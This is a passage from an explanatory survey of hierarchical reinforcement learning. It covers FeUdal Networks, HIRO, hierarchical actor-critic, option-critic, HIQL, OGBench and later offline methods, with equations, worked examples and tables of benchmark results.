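*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 paper by Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, describes a manager and a worker that learn to play video games from screen images. The manager encodes each image as a vector s_t, its own representation of the situation. It outputs a goal g_t, a vector of the same size that gives the direction in which s should change over the next c steps (10 in the experiments). The manager learns the space in which these directions lie, whereas Dayan and Hinton had fixed their directions in advance.

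The worker chooses an action at every step. The program adds up the goals from roughly the last ten steps and compresses the sum into a vector of 16 numbers, w. The worker produces its own 16 numbers for each possible action, and the better these match w, the more likely it is to choose that action. The compression has no constant term, so it can't produce the same w regardless of the goal, and the worker can't learn to ignore the manager. Jameson had to deal with the same danger of an ignored manager in 1992. Commands have no definite end in this design, because a new goal arrives at every step and each old one drops out of the sum after about ten steps.

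The worker earns a bonus for moving in the commanded directions:

r^I_t = (1/c) Σᵢ₌₁ᶜ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It does not depend on the distance covered. The worker learns to maximise R + αR^I, where R is the future reward from the game, R^I is the future bonus and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Under strict reward hiding, the worker would maximise only the future bonus.

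It would be simplest to train both levels as one network and send the errors in the worker's actions back through the goals to the manager. But then the goals would be internal codes that need not refer to any change in the world. Vezhnevets and colleagues block that path and train the manager separately:

∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ))

θ stands for the manager's weights. A_t, the advantage, is the reward the agent went on to collect minus the reward the manager had predicted. If the result was better than predicted, the goal turns towards the direction in which the agent actually moved, and if it was worse, the goal turns away. The calculation treats the states as fixed, since the manager could otherwise improve the match by changing its description of the situation.

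For example, suppose s has only two numbers and the manager commands "east", (1, 0). Ten steps later, s has changed by (3, 4), which is 53° north of east, so the cosine between the goal and the change is 0.6. The agent collected 0.5 more reward than predicted. If the manager's only weight is the angle of its goal, the cosine rises by 0.8 per radian as the goal turns north. With a step size of 0.1, the goal turns north by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 radians, or about 2.3°.

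The update depends on where the agent ended up but not on which actions took it there. Vezhnevets and colleagues show that it is a correct policy gradient, meaning it points towards more reward on average, if the agent's actual directions follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around the commanded one. An untrained worker doesn't behave like this, but its bonus pushes it to do so over time. This manager learns from whatever transition took place, as HASSLE's controller did, whereas the feudal manager of 1992 learned nothing when a sub-manager disobeyed.

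### Montezuma's Revenge and the ablations

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of deadly traps to fetch a key before scoring any points. The flat agent used for comparison, a recurrent network with about as many weights, needed more than 300 million steps to get through this first room. Its score then stayed at 400 until about 900 million steps. The feudal agent got through the room in fewer than 200 million steps and eventually scored up to 2,600. Its most frequent subgoals there included the ladder and the key, which other researchers had previously chosen as subgoals by hand.

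The feudal agent also did much better on Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar and Frostbite, where rewards depend on actions far in the past. It matched the flat agent on Hero and Space Invaders but did worse on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. On several memory tasks in a 3D maze, the feudal agent learned faster and ended with higher scores. The learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly drawn settings, so these results are for well-tuned agents.

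Vezhnevets and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The worker's errors train the manager, and there is no bonus | Much worse |
| An ordinary policy gradient trains the manager | Much worse |
| Goals are positions instead of directions | Much worse |
| The worker earns only the bonus | Better than the three above, but worse than the full design |
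| The manager looks one step ahead instead of ten | Worse, but less so than with the other changes |
| The manager has an ordinary memory | Fails completely |

The fourth row is a direct test of strict reward hiding, which performed worse than the alternative. The best bonus weight, α, varied, and on Gravitar and Amidar a high α clearly went with high scores. The memory in the last row has ten parts that update in turn, so each part changes only every tenth step. This memory did not help a flat agent.

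The separation between levels also made it possible to reuse the manager. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. The researchers took a feudal agent trained this way, stretched the manager's timing fourfold and let the worker choose an action at every frame. In every game tested, this agent learned faster than agents trained from scratch, while a flat agent benefited from earlier training only in Ms. Pacman.

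### HIRO: a change of position as a command

A direction in a learned space means little until the manager has learned the space. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a system called HIRO, whose commands refer to the observed state itself. Every c steps, the higher controller outputs a desired change g_t, which asks the lower policy to bring the state close to s_t + g_t. In between, the program adjusts the command after each step so that the target stays in the same place:

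g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}

If a robot at position 0 gets the command +6 and moves to 1, the command becomes +5. The lower policy's reward is minus the distance that remains:

r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

HIRO returns to strict reward hiding, in which only the higher controller receives the task's reward. Unlike a feudal sub-manager, the lower policy receives a graded reward at every step, so it can learn to move towards targets before it has reached any of them and before the higher controller has learned anything useful.

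### Why old commands go out of date

The feudal agent uses its experience once and discards it, while HIRO stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. HIRO therefore needs far fewer environment steps, but non-stationarity becomes a worse problem because much of the stored experience comes from earlier versions of the lower policy.

Suppose a robot moves along a line and each command lasts two steps. Early in training, it is at 0 and gets the command +6. The unskilled lower policy moves it 1 unit at each step, so it ends at 2. Later, the lower policy has learned to cover half the remaining distance at each step, so the same command takes the robot to 3 and then to 4.5. If there is a reward for getting past 4, the stored early trip records +6 as earning nothing, although the same command would now earn the reward.

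HIRO keeps the stored states, actions and rewards but replaces the command. It looks for the command g̃ under which the current lower policy μ would most probably have taken the same actions. With random noise of fixed size in the actions, the log probability is, up to a constant,

−½ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

so the best command is the one with the smallest squared differences. In the example, the recorded actions were 1 and 1:

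| Candidate command | Actions the current policy would take | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 3 and 2.5 | 6.25 |
| +4 | 2 and 1.5 | 1.25 |
| +2 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +2.5 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 |

The second action in each row is what the policy would do at position 1, where the robot actually was. HIRO therefore stores the trip under the command +2.5, which fits slightly better than the distance the robot covered. It can't try every command, so it compares ten: the original, the actual change of state and eight random ones close to that change.

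Nachum and colleagues also tried a standard correction that keeps the old command and weights each trip by how much more or less likely its actions have become. The correction is right on average but very erratic. For example, if each of ten actions is now half as likely as before, the trip's weight falls to about a thousandth. The method didn't work well in their tests.

### An ant that has to move a block

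The main tests used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to learn both how to walk and where to go. In Gather, it scores a point for each apple and loses one for each bomb. Maze is a U-shaped corridor. In Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into a position where it closes the way, so the ant has to go round to the left and push it aside. In Fall, the ant must push a block into a chasm and walk across it.

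In Maze, Push and Fall, the higher controller received a reward at every step equal to minus the distance to the target. The table shows the score for Gather and the success rate for the other tasks, for the best policy within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With a learned goal space | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
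| With the 2017 manager update | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With rewards for direction only | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With all three changes | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six skills learned beforehand | 1.92 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Flat learner with an exploration bonus | 1.42 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The three changes come from FeUdal Networks. Nachum and colleagues built them into HIRO because the original code was not public, so the zeros don't show that the original system would have failed. They do suggest that a learned goal space hurts performance when the raw state already contains useful positions. The Atari agent had only images, and the pixel difference between two images is a poor measure of how far apart two situations are.

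HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks without its correction, but the correction clearly improved results in Push and Fall. The researchers also tried to avoid needing the correction by training the lower policy for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This lowered performance in the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different skills at different stages, but beat full HIRO in Gather. They took the Gather result as a sign that the correction is imperfect. A flat version of their learner made almost no progress.

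### Hierarchical actor-critic: three kinds of stored experience

Levy, Platt and colleagues developed hierarchical actor-critic (HAC) independently of HIRO and presented it in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017; conference version 2019). HAC can have more than two levels. Each level above the lowest outputs a state for the level below to reach, and the command ends when the level below reaches that state or has made H attempts. At the lowest level, an attempt is a single action.

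HIRO evaluates a command by what the current lower policy does with it. HAC trains each level as if the levels below it were already perfect, so the outcome of a command doesn't change as those levels learn. HAC does this by storing three kinds of experience.

In a simple example, a robot can move up to 1 unit per step along a line, H is 5 and the flag it has to reach is at 30. From position 0, the higher level sends the robot to 5, but it gets only to 3. The next command takes it to 7. The higher level then asks for 20, and five steps later the robot is at 11. The program can store records like these for the higher level:

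| Kind of experience | Start | Command | Final goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | 0 | 3 | 30 | −1 |
| Hindsight goal | 7 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Subgoal test | 7 | 20 | 30 | −5 |

A hindsight action replaces the command with the state the robot reached. The early trip in the HIRO example, from 0 to 2 under the command +6, would go into HAC's memory as "go to 2". A perfect lower policy given that command would have reached the same state, so the record stays true however much the real lower policy changes. The reward is −1 for every command that doesn't achieve the final goal and 0 for one that does, which favours trips with few commands.

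Every level uses hindsight experience replay, storing records in which the hindsight goal replaces the original goal. The robot never reached the flag, so without these records the higher level would receive only rewards of −1 or worse.

These two kinds of record cover only places the robot can reach within five steps. The network that estimates the values therefore gets no data on a command such as 20, and if it rates that command highly by accident, the higher level will keep sending it. Subgoal tests prevent this. In 30% of cases, the lower levels act without their usual random exploration, and the higher level receives a penalty of −H if they miss the subgoal. The record of this penalty has no term for future reward, so the penalty doesn't depend on where the robot stopped.

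A reachable subgoal that the lower policy hasn't mastered yet gets both penalties and favourable hindsight records. The program stores a hindsight record after every command, so these outnumber the penalties and keep the subgoal's value closer to what a perfect lower policy could achieve. Among routes that lead to the goal, the higher level is then more likely to choose one the lower policy can already manage.

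Levy and colleagues confirmed that the tests matter. Agents without them learned to set impossible subgoals. Agents penalized for every missed subgoal, even when random exploration caused the miss, became too cautious and set subgoals so close together that the higher level had to learn long chains of them.

### One, two and three levels

The tasks were navigating small grid worlds, balancing a pendulum upright, reaching a position with a robot arm, and moving the ant, both in the open and in four rooms. In the robot tasks, H was 10 with three levels. The top level can then cover up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 actions with ten commands, and no level has to learn a sequence of more than ten decisions. With two levels, H was between 20 and 30.

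Agents with three levels did better than those with two in every task, and both did better than flat, one-level agents. These results are averages over 50 runs in the grid worlds and at least seven in the robot tasks. The flat agents also used hindsight experience replay, so replay alone can't explain the gain. Levy and colleagues describe HAC as the first system to learn three levels at once with continuous states and actions. They point out that Schmidhuber's 1991 design also allowed for several levels, but had to train them one at a time from the bottom up.

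The tabular version of HAC brings back Kaelbling's all-goals updating. It needs no subgoal tests because its table starts with very low values, so untested commands keep low values.

HAC with two levels clearly outperformed HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and the open-ground ant task. Levy and colleagues attribute this to hindsight goals, which HIRO lacks, and to HIRO's higher level possibly having to wait for the lower policy to settle. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared the two relabelling methods inside a single system. Both sped up learning in the U-shaped ant maze, but HIRO's did better. The two results are compatible if HAC's advantage came from its hindsight goals or from the rarity of rewards in its tasks. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) adopted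 all three of HAC's techniques and found each of them effective.

HAC's stable records depend on two assumptions. The first is that a perfect lower policy could repeat whatever the agent has done. On Kaelbling's slippery grid, the agent often arrived somewhere by luck, and in a hindsight record that would count as something the agent can do at will. The second is that only the final goal matters. The higher level's reward ignores what happens on the way, because the path a perfect lower policy would have taken is unknown. A penalty for entering a puddle would therefore have no effect on the higher level's choice of subgoals. Kaelbling's landmark method had a similar restriction.

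### Option-critic: options without goals

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) took the opposite approach. The designer specifies only the number of options. Each option's policy and termination condition β have adjustable weights, and every option can start anywhere. The task's reward trains everything, so there are no subgoals, bonuses or reward hiding. Bacon, Harb and Precup argue that learning to reach a subgoal can take as much work as solving the whole task, and that a separate reward doesn't account for how a change to one option affects the rest.

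The rule for ending an option follows from a short calculation. When the agent arrives in state s′ while running option o, its expected future reward is

U(o, s′) = (1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β V(s′)

Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with o, and V(s′) is the value of choosing again. As β rises, U changes at the rate V(s′) − Q(s′, o), so learning makes an option more likely to end wherever a new choice is worth more than continuing. Bacon and colleagues compare this to interruption in the options framework. Interruption applies the comparison as a fixed rule, while option-critic gradually adjusts β to reflect it.

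They tested the method in the grid of four rooms. The goal stayed in a doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random place in another room. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with options learned the first task about as fast as flat agents and recovered faster after the move. Their options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. Agents with eight options also beat the flat deep Q-network on three of the four Atari games tested.

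The 2017 feudal agent scored about the same as option-critic on one of those games, Seaquest, and more than 20 times as much on another, Asterix. It also used a stronger underlying learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of goals. Nachum and colleagues could not get any of their versions of option-critic to work on the ant tasks. They suspected that the distant task reward was not enough to train the options to walk.

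### Why options shrink or take over

Suppose that V(s′) is the value of the best option, 5.0. For an option worth 4.9, the rate V − Q is 0.1, so β rises. For the best option, the rate is 0, so β stays the same. The rate is never negative, so β never falls. The estimates fluctuate during learning, and each option's value is sometimes slightly below the best, which raises its β. Eventually, options last a single step. The agent loses no reward, since single actions are always enough to earn it.

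To counteract this, Bacon and colleagues subtracted a margin of 0.01 from the rate. An option worth 4.995 then has a rate of 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005, so its β falls and it lasts longer. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) developed the margin into a "deliberation cost" for switching. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes it as how much better a new option must be to replace the current one.

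The margin can also cause the opposite failure. If it were 1 in this example, the rate would be negative for both options, and whichever one the agent started with would never end. All options learn from the same reward, and a single policy can learn the whole task, so the agent has no reason to keep a second option. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that both failures reduce option-critic to flat learning. According to Klissarov and colleagues, how to choose the margin for a particular environment remains an open question.

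*The Termination Critic* (2019) trains the termination rule β on a different objective, making the state where an option ends as predictable as possible. This kept the options from all becoming the same, even though their policies still shared one reward. An option that always ends in the same state has something very like a subgoal, so this design reintroduces goals through the termination rule.

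Even where option-critic improves with more options, longer-lasting behaviour may not be the reason. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, repeated the four-room experiment with a cost of 1 per step and compared learned endings with options that always end after one step. They measured the average number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000:

| Options | Learned endings | Always one step | Always one step, with 10% random actions in training |
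|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

The first two columns are nearly identical, so the improvement can't come from options that last several steps. Liu and Jing traced it to a fault in the original settings, which make an option's policy commit almost immediately to the first action that looks good. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of the squares, however many options there were. But with eight options, all eight were wrong in only 3.9% of the squares, so the agent could usually find one that worked. Taking random actions during training fixes the fault, and a single option then does best.

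If the rule for ending options and the rule for choosing them use the same values, option-critic's training provably moves towards ending every option at every step. The later remedies change the objective, so they may still help despite this proof. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on option-critic for networks that divide their work among specialised parts.

### Old problems in new forms

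In all four systems, a higher controller that learns from the task's reward chooses what happens next. They differ on the other questions:

| System | Command | Reward for the lower policy | When the command ends | Where subgoals come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks | A direction | Bonus and task reward | Fades over about ten steps | A learned space |
| HIRO | A change of position | Closeness to the target | After c steps | Any change within set limits |
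| HAC | A state to reach | −1 per action until arrival | On arrival or after H attempts | Any state |
| Option-critic | A choice of option | Task reward | With a learned probability | None |

The three systems with goals no longer need a person to divide the world into regions. HAC's higher level can also set an exact location as a goal, so it could send the agent in the feudal maze through d2, on the correct side of the wall. It can do this because every level receives the complete state, which means HAC loses the efficiency of information hiding. The higher levels make fewer decisions than a flat learner, but they must choose each goal from all possible states.

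Designers now supply their knowledge through the definition of a goal. HIRO's commands specify positions and joint angles but not speeds, and its designers limited them to 10 units in each horizontal direction. Levy and colleagues set by hand how close the agent must come to a subgoal for it to count as reached. These choices are easy to make for a walking robot whose coordinates are known, but much harder for a robot that has only a camera.

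Reward hiding is also unsettled. FeUdal Networks did better when the worker received the task's reward, whereas HIRO succeeded without it. Klissarov and colleagues write that nobody has yet thoroughly examined how best to combine the task's reward with the reward for meeting the manager's goals. They add that if the task's reward is rare, a poorly trained manager may set goals from which the worker learns nothing useful. HIRO's navigation tasks avoided this problem by giving a reward at every step. A later extension of HAC instead adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, because a manager that has never received a reward has no other basis for choosing between subgoals.

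## Tests of whether subgoals help, 2019–2026

HIRO's ant learned to push a block out of its way, while a flat version of the same learner made almost no progress. This result does not show which part of the hierarchy helped, because the two agents differed in several ways. HIRO's higher controller learned from ten steps at a time, chose places for the ant to reach instead of joint movements, and kept the ant heading for the same place for ten steps. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested these differences separately.

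### One difference at a time

They sorted the usual explanations into four:

| | Longer stretches of time | More meaningful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards pass back over many steps at once | The value of a place is easier to learn than the value of a joint movement |
| Exploration | The ant moves the same way for long enough to get somewhere | Random places cover more ground than random joint movements |

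The ant's four tasks were to walk through a U-shaped maze, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target, and do the same inside a maze. Flat agents did not solve any of them within 10 million steps.

For the first test, Nachum and colleagues split HIRO's ten-step interval into two settings. One determined how many steps of experience the higher controller trained on at a time, and the other determined how long the ant followed each command while collecting experience. The training interval hardly mattered as long as it was longer than one step. Following each command for longer helped in three of the four tasks, but the ant made some progress even when it got a new command at every step.

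In the second test, a flat agent learned alongside HIRO, taking 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. If places were easier to learn about than joint movements, this agent should have fallen behind despite the good data. It did about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped maze, as long as it used multi-step rewards.

With multi-step rewards, an agent adds up the rewards of several steps before adding its estimate of the rewards that follow. In the corridor of eleven squares, a flat learner that adds up three steps changes the values of squares 7, 8 and 9 on its first trip, and the value of square 0 on its fourth trip instead of its tenth. A flat learner can thus get the faster spread of rewards that people expect from a second level. On the ant tasks, however, a flat agent with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's data still failed.

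### Flat agents that explore in longer stretches

Nachum and colleagues built two flat systems to test the remaining explanation, exploration. In the first, called Explore & Exploit, one policy learned to earn the task's reward and another learned to reach places that the program drew at random, each fairly close to the last. Every few steps the program chose which policy would control the ant, picking the place-reaching policy 20% of the time. Both policies learned from all the experience.

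The second system, Switching Ensemble, had no goals. Its five policies all learned from the task's reward, and the program picked one at random every few steps.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse than HIRO when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse when a block stood in the ant's way. Both usually did much better when a policy stayed in control for several steps.

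So most of HIRO's advantage on these tasks came from the way it explored. But the explorer in Explore & Exploit still takes a goal as an input, so the test removes the higher controller and keeps the goal command. The corridor agent described at the beginning also found the reward sooner by walking to randomly chosen squares. In both cases, a person decided what counted as a goal. Nachum and colleagues defined the ant's goals as horizontal positions, which suits tasks about moving around.

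Nachum and colleagues also found that a single network for both policies did worse than two separate ones, both in HIRO and in Explore & Exploit. They limit their conclusions to these tasks and to commands of fixed length, and they did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent move from one task to another. They cite a 2008 study by Jong and others that reached a similar conclusion about options, tracing most of the benefit to exploration and to experience replay, which a flat agent can use too.

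### HIQL: learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trips and can't explore during training. Zhou and Kao (2025) point out in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that if a hierarchy helps in this setting, better exploration can't be the reason.

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) presented a hierarchy for this setting. The method first learns one goal-conditioned value function, V(s, g). The reward is −1 for every step before the goal, so V(s, g) is roughly minus the number of steps from s to g. The training rule gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected, which moves the estimate towards the best behaviour in the recordings without estimating the outcomes of unrecorded actions.

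Both policies then learn by imitating the recordings. The higher one learns to output the state that the recorded agent reached k steps later, and the lower one learns the action that the recorded agent took on the way there. Some examples count for more than others:

- weight of a subgoal: exp(β [V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)])
- weight of an action: exp(β [V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) − V(s_t, s_{t+k})])

With β = 0.1, a stretch of recording that brought the agent 20 steps closer to the goal has a weight of 7.4, and one that brought it 5 steps closer has 1.6. The lower policy's weight depends only on progress towards the subgoal, which amounts to reward hiding. Both weights use the same V.

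HIQL's subgoals are places that the recorded agent reached. Each is given as a code of ten numbers from inside the value network, because a whole camera image would be hard to predict. HIQL chooses a new subgoal at every step. Holding a subgoal for longer made little difference, so the benefit doesn't come from committing to one.

### Why a noisy estimate can still rank nearby subgoals

Park and colleagues use an agent that can step left or right along a line to explain why a second policy can help even though it uses the same values as the first. Suppose the goal is 100 squares to the right. The correct value is −99 for the next square to the right and −101 for the next square to the left. If the learned values are typically off by about 10%, each has an error of around 10, which can easily hide a difference of only 2.

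The higher controller compares the squares 10 steps away on either side, whose values are −90 and −110. The difference is now 20, while the errors are still around 10. The lower policy then has a subgoal only 10 squares away, so it compares −9 with −11. The difference is again 2, but the errors are now around 1.

Park and colleagues work out the probabilities. If the goal is T squares away and each error is random, with a standard deviation of σ times the correct value, a flat policy goes the wrong way with probability

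Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a hierarchy with subgoals k squares away, the probability is at most

Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)))

The first term is the higher level's error and the second is the lower level's. For T = 100 and σ = 0.1, this gives:

| Distance to the subgoal | Higher level wrong | Lower level wrong | Wrong step, at most |
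|---|---|---|---|
| No subgoal | – | – | 44% |
| 2 | 39% | Almost never | 39% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 50 | Almost never | 39% | 39% |

The calculation assumes that errors for different squares are independent, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in continuous worlds. A network often makes similar errors for neighbouring states. These errors would cancel when a flat policy compares two adjacent squares, so the table probably overstates the flat policy's difficulty.

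In a maze game, the learned values did become noisier as the distance to the goal increased. In mazes outside the training data, HIQL chose the correct action 59.9% of the time for goals at least 50 steps away, compared with 47.5% for a flat learner. For goals at all distances, the figures were 68.0% and 60.3%.

### Scores against flat learners

The 2023 tests included two methods that only imitate the recordings and ignore values, one flat and one with subgoals. These are average scores out of 100 over eight runs:

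| Task | Flat imitation | Imitation with subgoals | Flat learner with values | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 20.2 | 63.9 | 50.7 | 88.2 |
| Ant in a maze twice that size | 14.4 | 39.4 | 21.6 | 52.9 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 38.5 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| Robot arm with more varied recordings | 17.3 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 43.8 |

Subgoals helped in the mazes even without values, but with the robot arms they helped only in combination with values. There, imitation with subgoals did worse than plain imitation. The last row is uncertain because HIQL's standard deviation there was 39.5. In a medium-sized maze, HIQL scored 86.8, while a method that models whole trips with a Transformer scored 100.

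HIQL generally did best with subgoals 25 to 50 steps ahead and poorly with subgoals 5 or fewer steps ahead. It could also use recordings that don't show the agent's actions, such as videos, because only the lower policy needs actions. With actions for a quarter of the trips, it still scored 88.9 in the large maze, but its score in an even larger one fell to 38.2.

The method's main limitation is that its value function learns from states alone, so it can't separate the effect of a good action from luck and treats every lucky outcome as one the agent can repeat. HAC's hindsight records have the same weakness.

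### OGBench

Most earlier tests for this kind of learning were short or had only one goal. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) assembled a larger set, *OGBench*, with 85 datasets of recorded behavior from eight types of environment. An agent has to reach five different goals in each task. A simulated humanoid needs about 3,000 steps to cross its largest maze, compared with about 400 for the longest task in the older ant mazes.

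Many tasks require the agent to combine parts of different recordings. For example, the recordings may show a robot arm moving one cube at a time, while the goal may require it to move two. Some mazes include random events because many methods, including HIQL, assume there are none. For each type of task, the designers aimed to include at least one that the best existing method solved only 20 to 30% of the time.

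### A flat policy that learns from subgoals

Zhou and Kao used 20 of these collections to test a flat method called SAW. The table shows success rates in percent. The second column is for a flat policy that uses the same kind of value function as HIQL, and the third is for the best of the benchmark's five flat methods:

| Task | Flat, same kind of values | Best flat method in OGBench | HIQL | SAW |
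|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| Moving point, giant maze | 0 | 68 | 46 | 68 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 53 | 68 | 15 | 72 |
| Robot arm, drawer, window and buttons | 42 | 51 | 38 | 63 |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 1 | 47 | 6 | 10 |
| Robot arm, one cube, from images | 60 | 60 | 89 | 88 |

The closest test of a second level is to compare the flat method in the second column with HIQL. HIQL's success rate was higher for the ant (65% against 0%) but lower for the single cube (15% against 53%). The choice of flat method matters just as much. A flat method designed around distances beat HIQL in the point maze, and contrastive reinforcement learning, also flat, beat it by a wide margin when the ant had only images.

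SAW performs about as well as HIQL or better on most of the tasks, without sending any commands when it acts. Like HIQL, it learns a value function and a policy for nearby goals. It then trains a single policy π(a | s, g) for distant goals. For each state, it takes a later state w from the same recording and shifts the single policy towards what the nearby-goal policy would do to reach w. The shift is larger if w is on a good route to g. SAW never has to generate a subgoal, because every w comes from a recording. Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler made a similar proposal in 1992, to turn a working chain of programs into one program with its own name.

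Zhou and Kao changed the settings for learning values in the single-cube task, where SAW reached 72%. With the usual settings, it reached only 32%.

They also tested whether noisy values fully explain HIQL's success. They trained a flat policy by scoring each action on its progress towards a subgoal, which should remove most of the noise. In the large ant maze, this policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat policy and 90% for a version of HIQL. Less noisy values therefore accounted for only part of the gain.

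Zhou and Kao attribute much of the rest to the recordings. Suppose someone walks from the kitchen to the hall, then to the garage, then to the garden. The first step is a good example of how to get to the hall, but not of how to get to the garden if the kitchen has a back door. Recorded actions are more often right for places the agent reached soon afterwards, and HIQL trains its lower policy only on such places.

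HIQL's short code for subgoals makes them easier for the higher level to choose but harder for the lower level to act on. In the giant mazes, HIQL failed if it had to predict complete states. But SAW did worse when Zhou and Kao gave its short-range policy HIQL's code in place of complete states.

### A billion recorded steps

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether a flat learner could catch up if it had enough data. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were the giant humanoid maze, two puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons that also switch their neighbours, and a table with eight cubes to arrange. The agents received exact positions instead of images, so that poor vision couldn't explain a failure.

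None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and none ever succeeded with the eight cubes. A network 35 times as large, with 591 million weights, did better on some tasks but still fell far short.

Park and colleagues blame the number of steps for two problems, the first of which is error in value estimates. They built a combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A one-step learner bases each value on its estimate for the next position, so an error at the end can pass through thousands of estimates. A learner that adds up 64 rewards before relying on another estimate needs a chain of only 64 estimates for the longest lock. The two learners' estimates were about equally internally consistent, but the one-step learner's were much farther from the correct values. Its success rate also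 fell faster as the lock got longer.

The second concerns the policy. Even with perfect values, a policy for distant goals can be hard for one network to learn, because the right action may depend on the layout of the whole world. A subgoal gives the lower policy a simpler problem.

They compared methods that address either difficulty, or both. The last column shows success with the eight cubes, averaged over five goals, after a million training steps on the largest dataset:

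| Method | Multi-step values | Subgoals | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat learner | No | No | 0% |
| Flat learner with multi-step rewards | Yes | No | 0% |
| Imitation with subgoals | Uses no values | Yes | 20% |
| HIQL | No | Yes | 1% |
| SHARSA | Yes | Yes | 20% |

SHARSA, the paper's own method, learns from the recordings to generate states like those that come 25 or 50 steps later. To choose a subgoal, it generates 32 candidates and takes the one with the highest value. Schmidhuber's generator instead adjusted the subgoal along the slope of the value function. The researchers avoided this because a button is either on or off, with no slope between the two. When they tested it, the results were worse, especially on the puzzles.

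With the cubes, subgoals were essential and values added nothing, since plain imitation with subgoals did as well as SHARSA. In the giant humanoid maze, by contrast, the flat learner with multi-step rewards did better than HIQL on the larger datasets. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them. Park and colleagues say that using two levels reduces the accumulation of errors but does not remove it, and they leave open how to add more levels simply.

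OGBench also has versions of its tasks with one fixed goal, which researchers use to test ordinary learning from reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses these versions, including 50 tasks in its standard set. Scores on them aren't comparable with the ones above, because the agent never has to respond to a new goal.

### Subgoals in words

A language model can supply subgoals that come from neither the designer nor the agent's own experience. Klissarov and colleagues treat such models as a separate source of structure. A model can score how well an observation matches a description, give feedback on behaviour, write a reward function in code or choose the actions itself. In their example, a robot uses a language model to plan over semantically meaningful skills instead of searching through sequences of motor commands.

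The knowledge in this case comes from the people who wrote the model's training text. They have often described opening a door before walking through it, so the agent doesn't need to find the doorway by accident first. A person can also follow and correct a plan made of commands such as "reach the stairs", which isn't possible with HIQL's ten numbers. But the text doesn't cover what this particular robot can do, so someone still has to supply a door-opening skill or a reward from which the lower policy can learn one.

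Park and colleagues compare hierarchical policies to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In both, each step is simpler than the whole problem.

### What makes a subgoal useful

Researchers have proposed several standards for a good subgoal, and each of them fails in some cases.

HAC penalises the higher level for setting subgoals that the lower policy can't reach. But the easiest subgoal to reach is the next state, which helps almost not at all. On the line with the goal 100 squares away, a higher level that sets subgoals one square ahead still has to solve the same problem as a flat policy. In Park and colleagues' 2023 tests, a method that uses the next state as its subgoal scored 29.8 in the largest ant maze, where HIQL scored 52.9.

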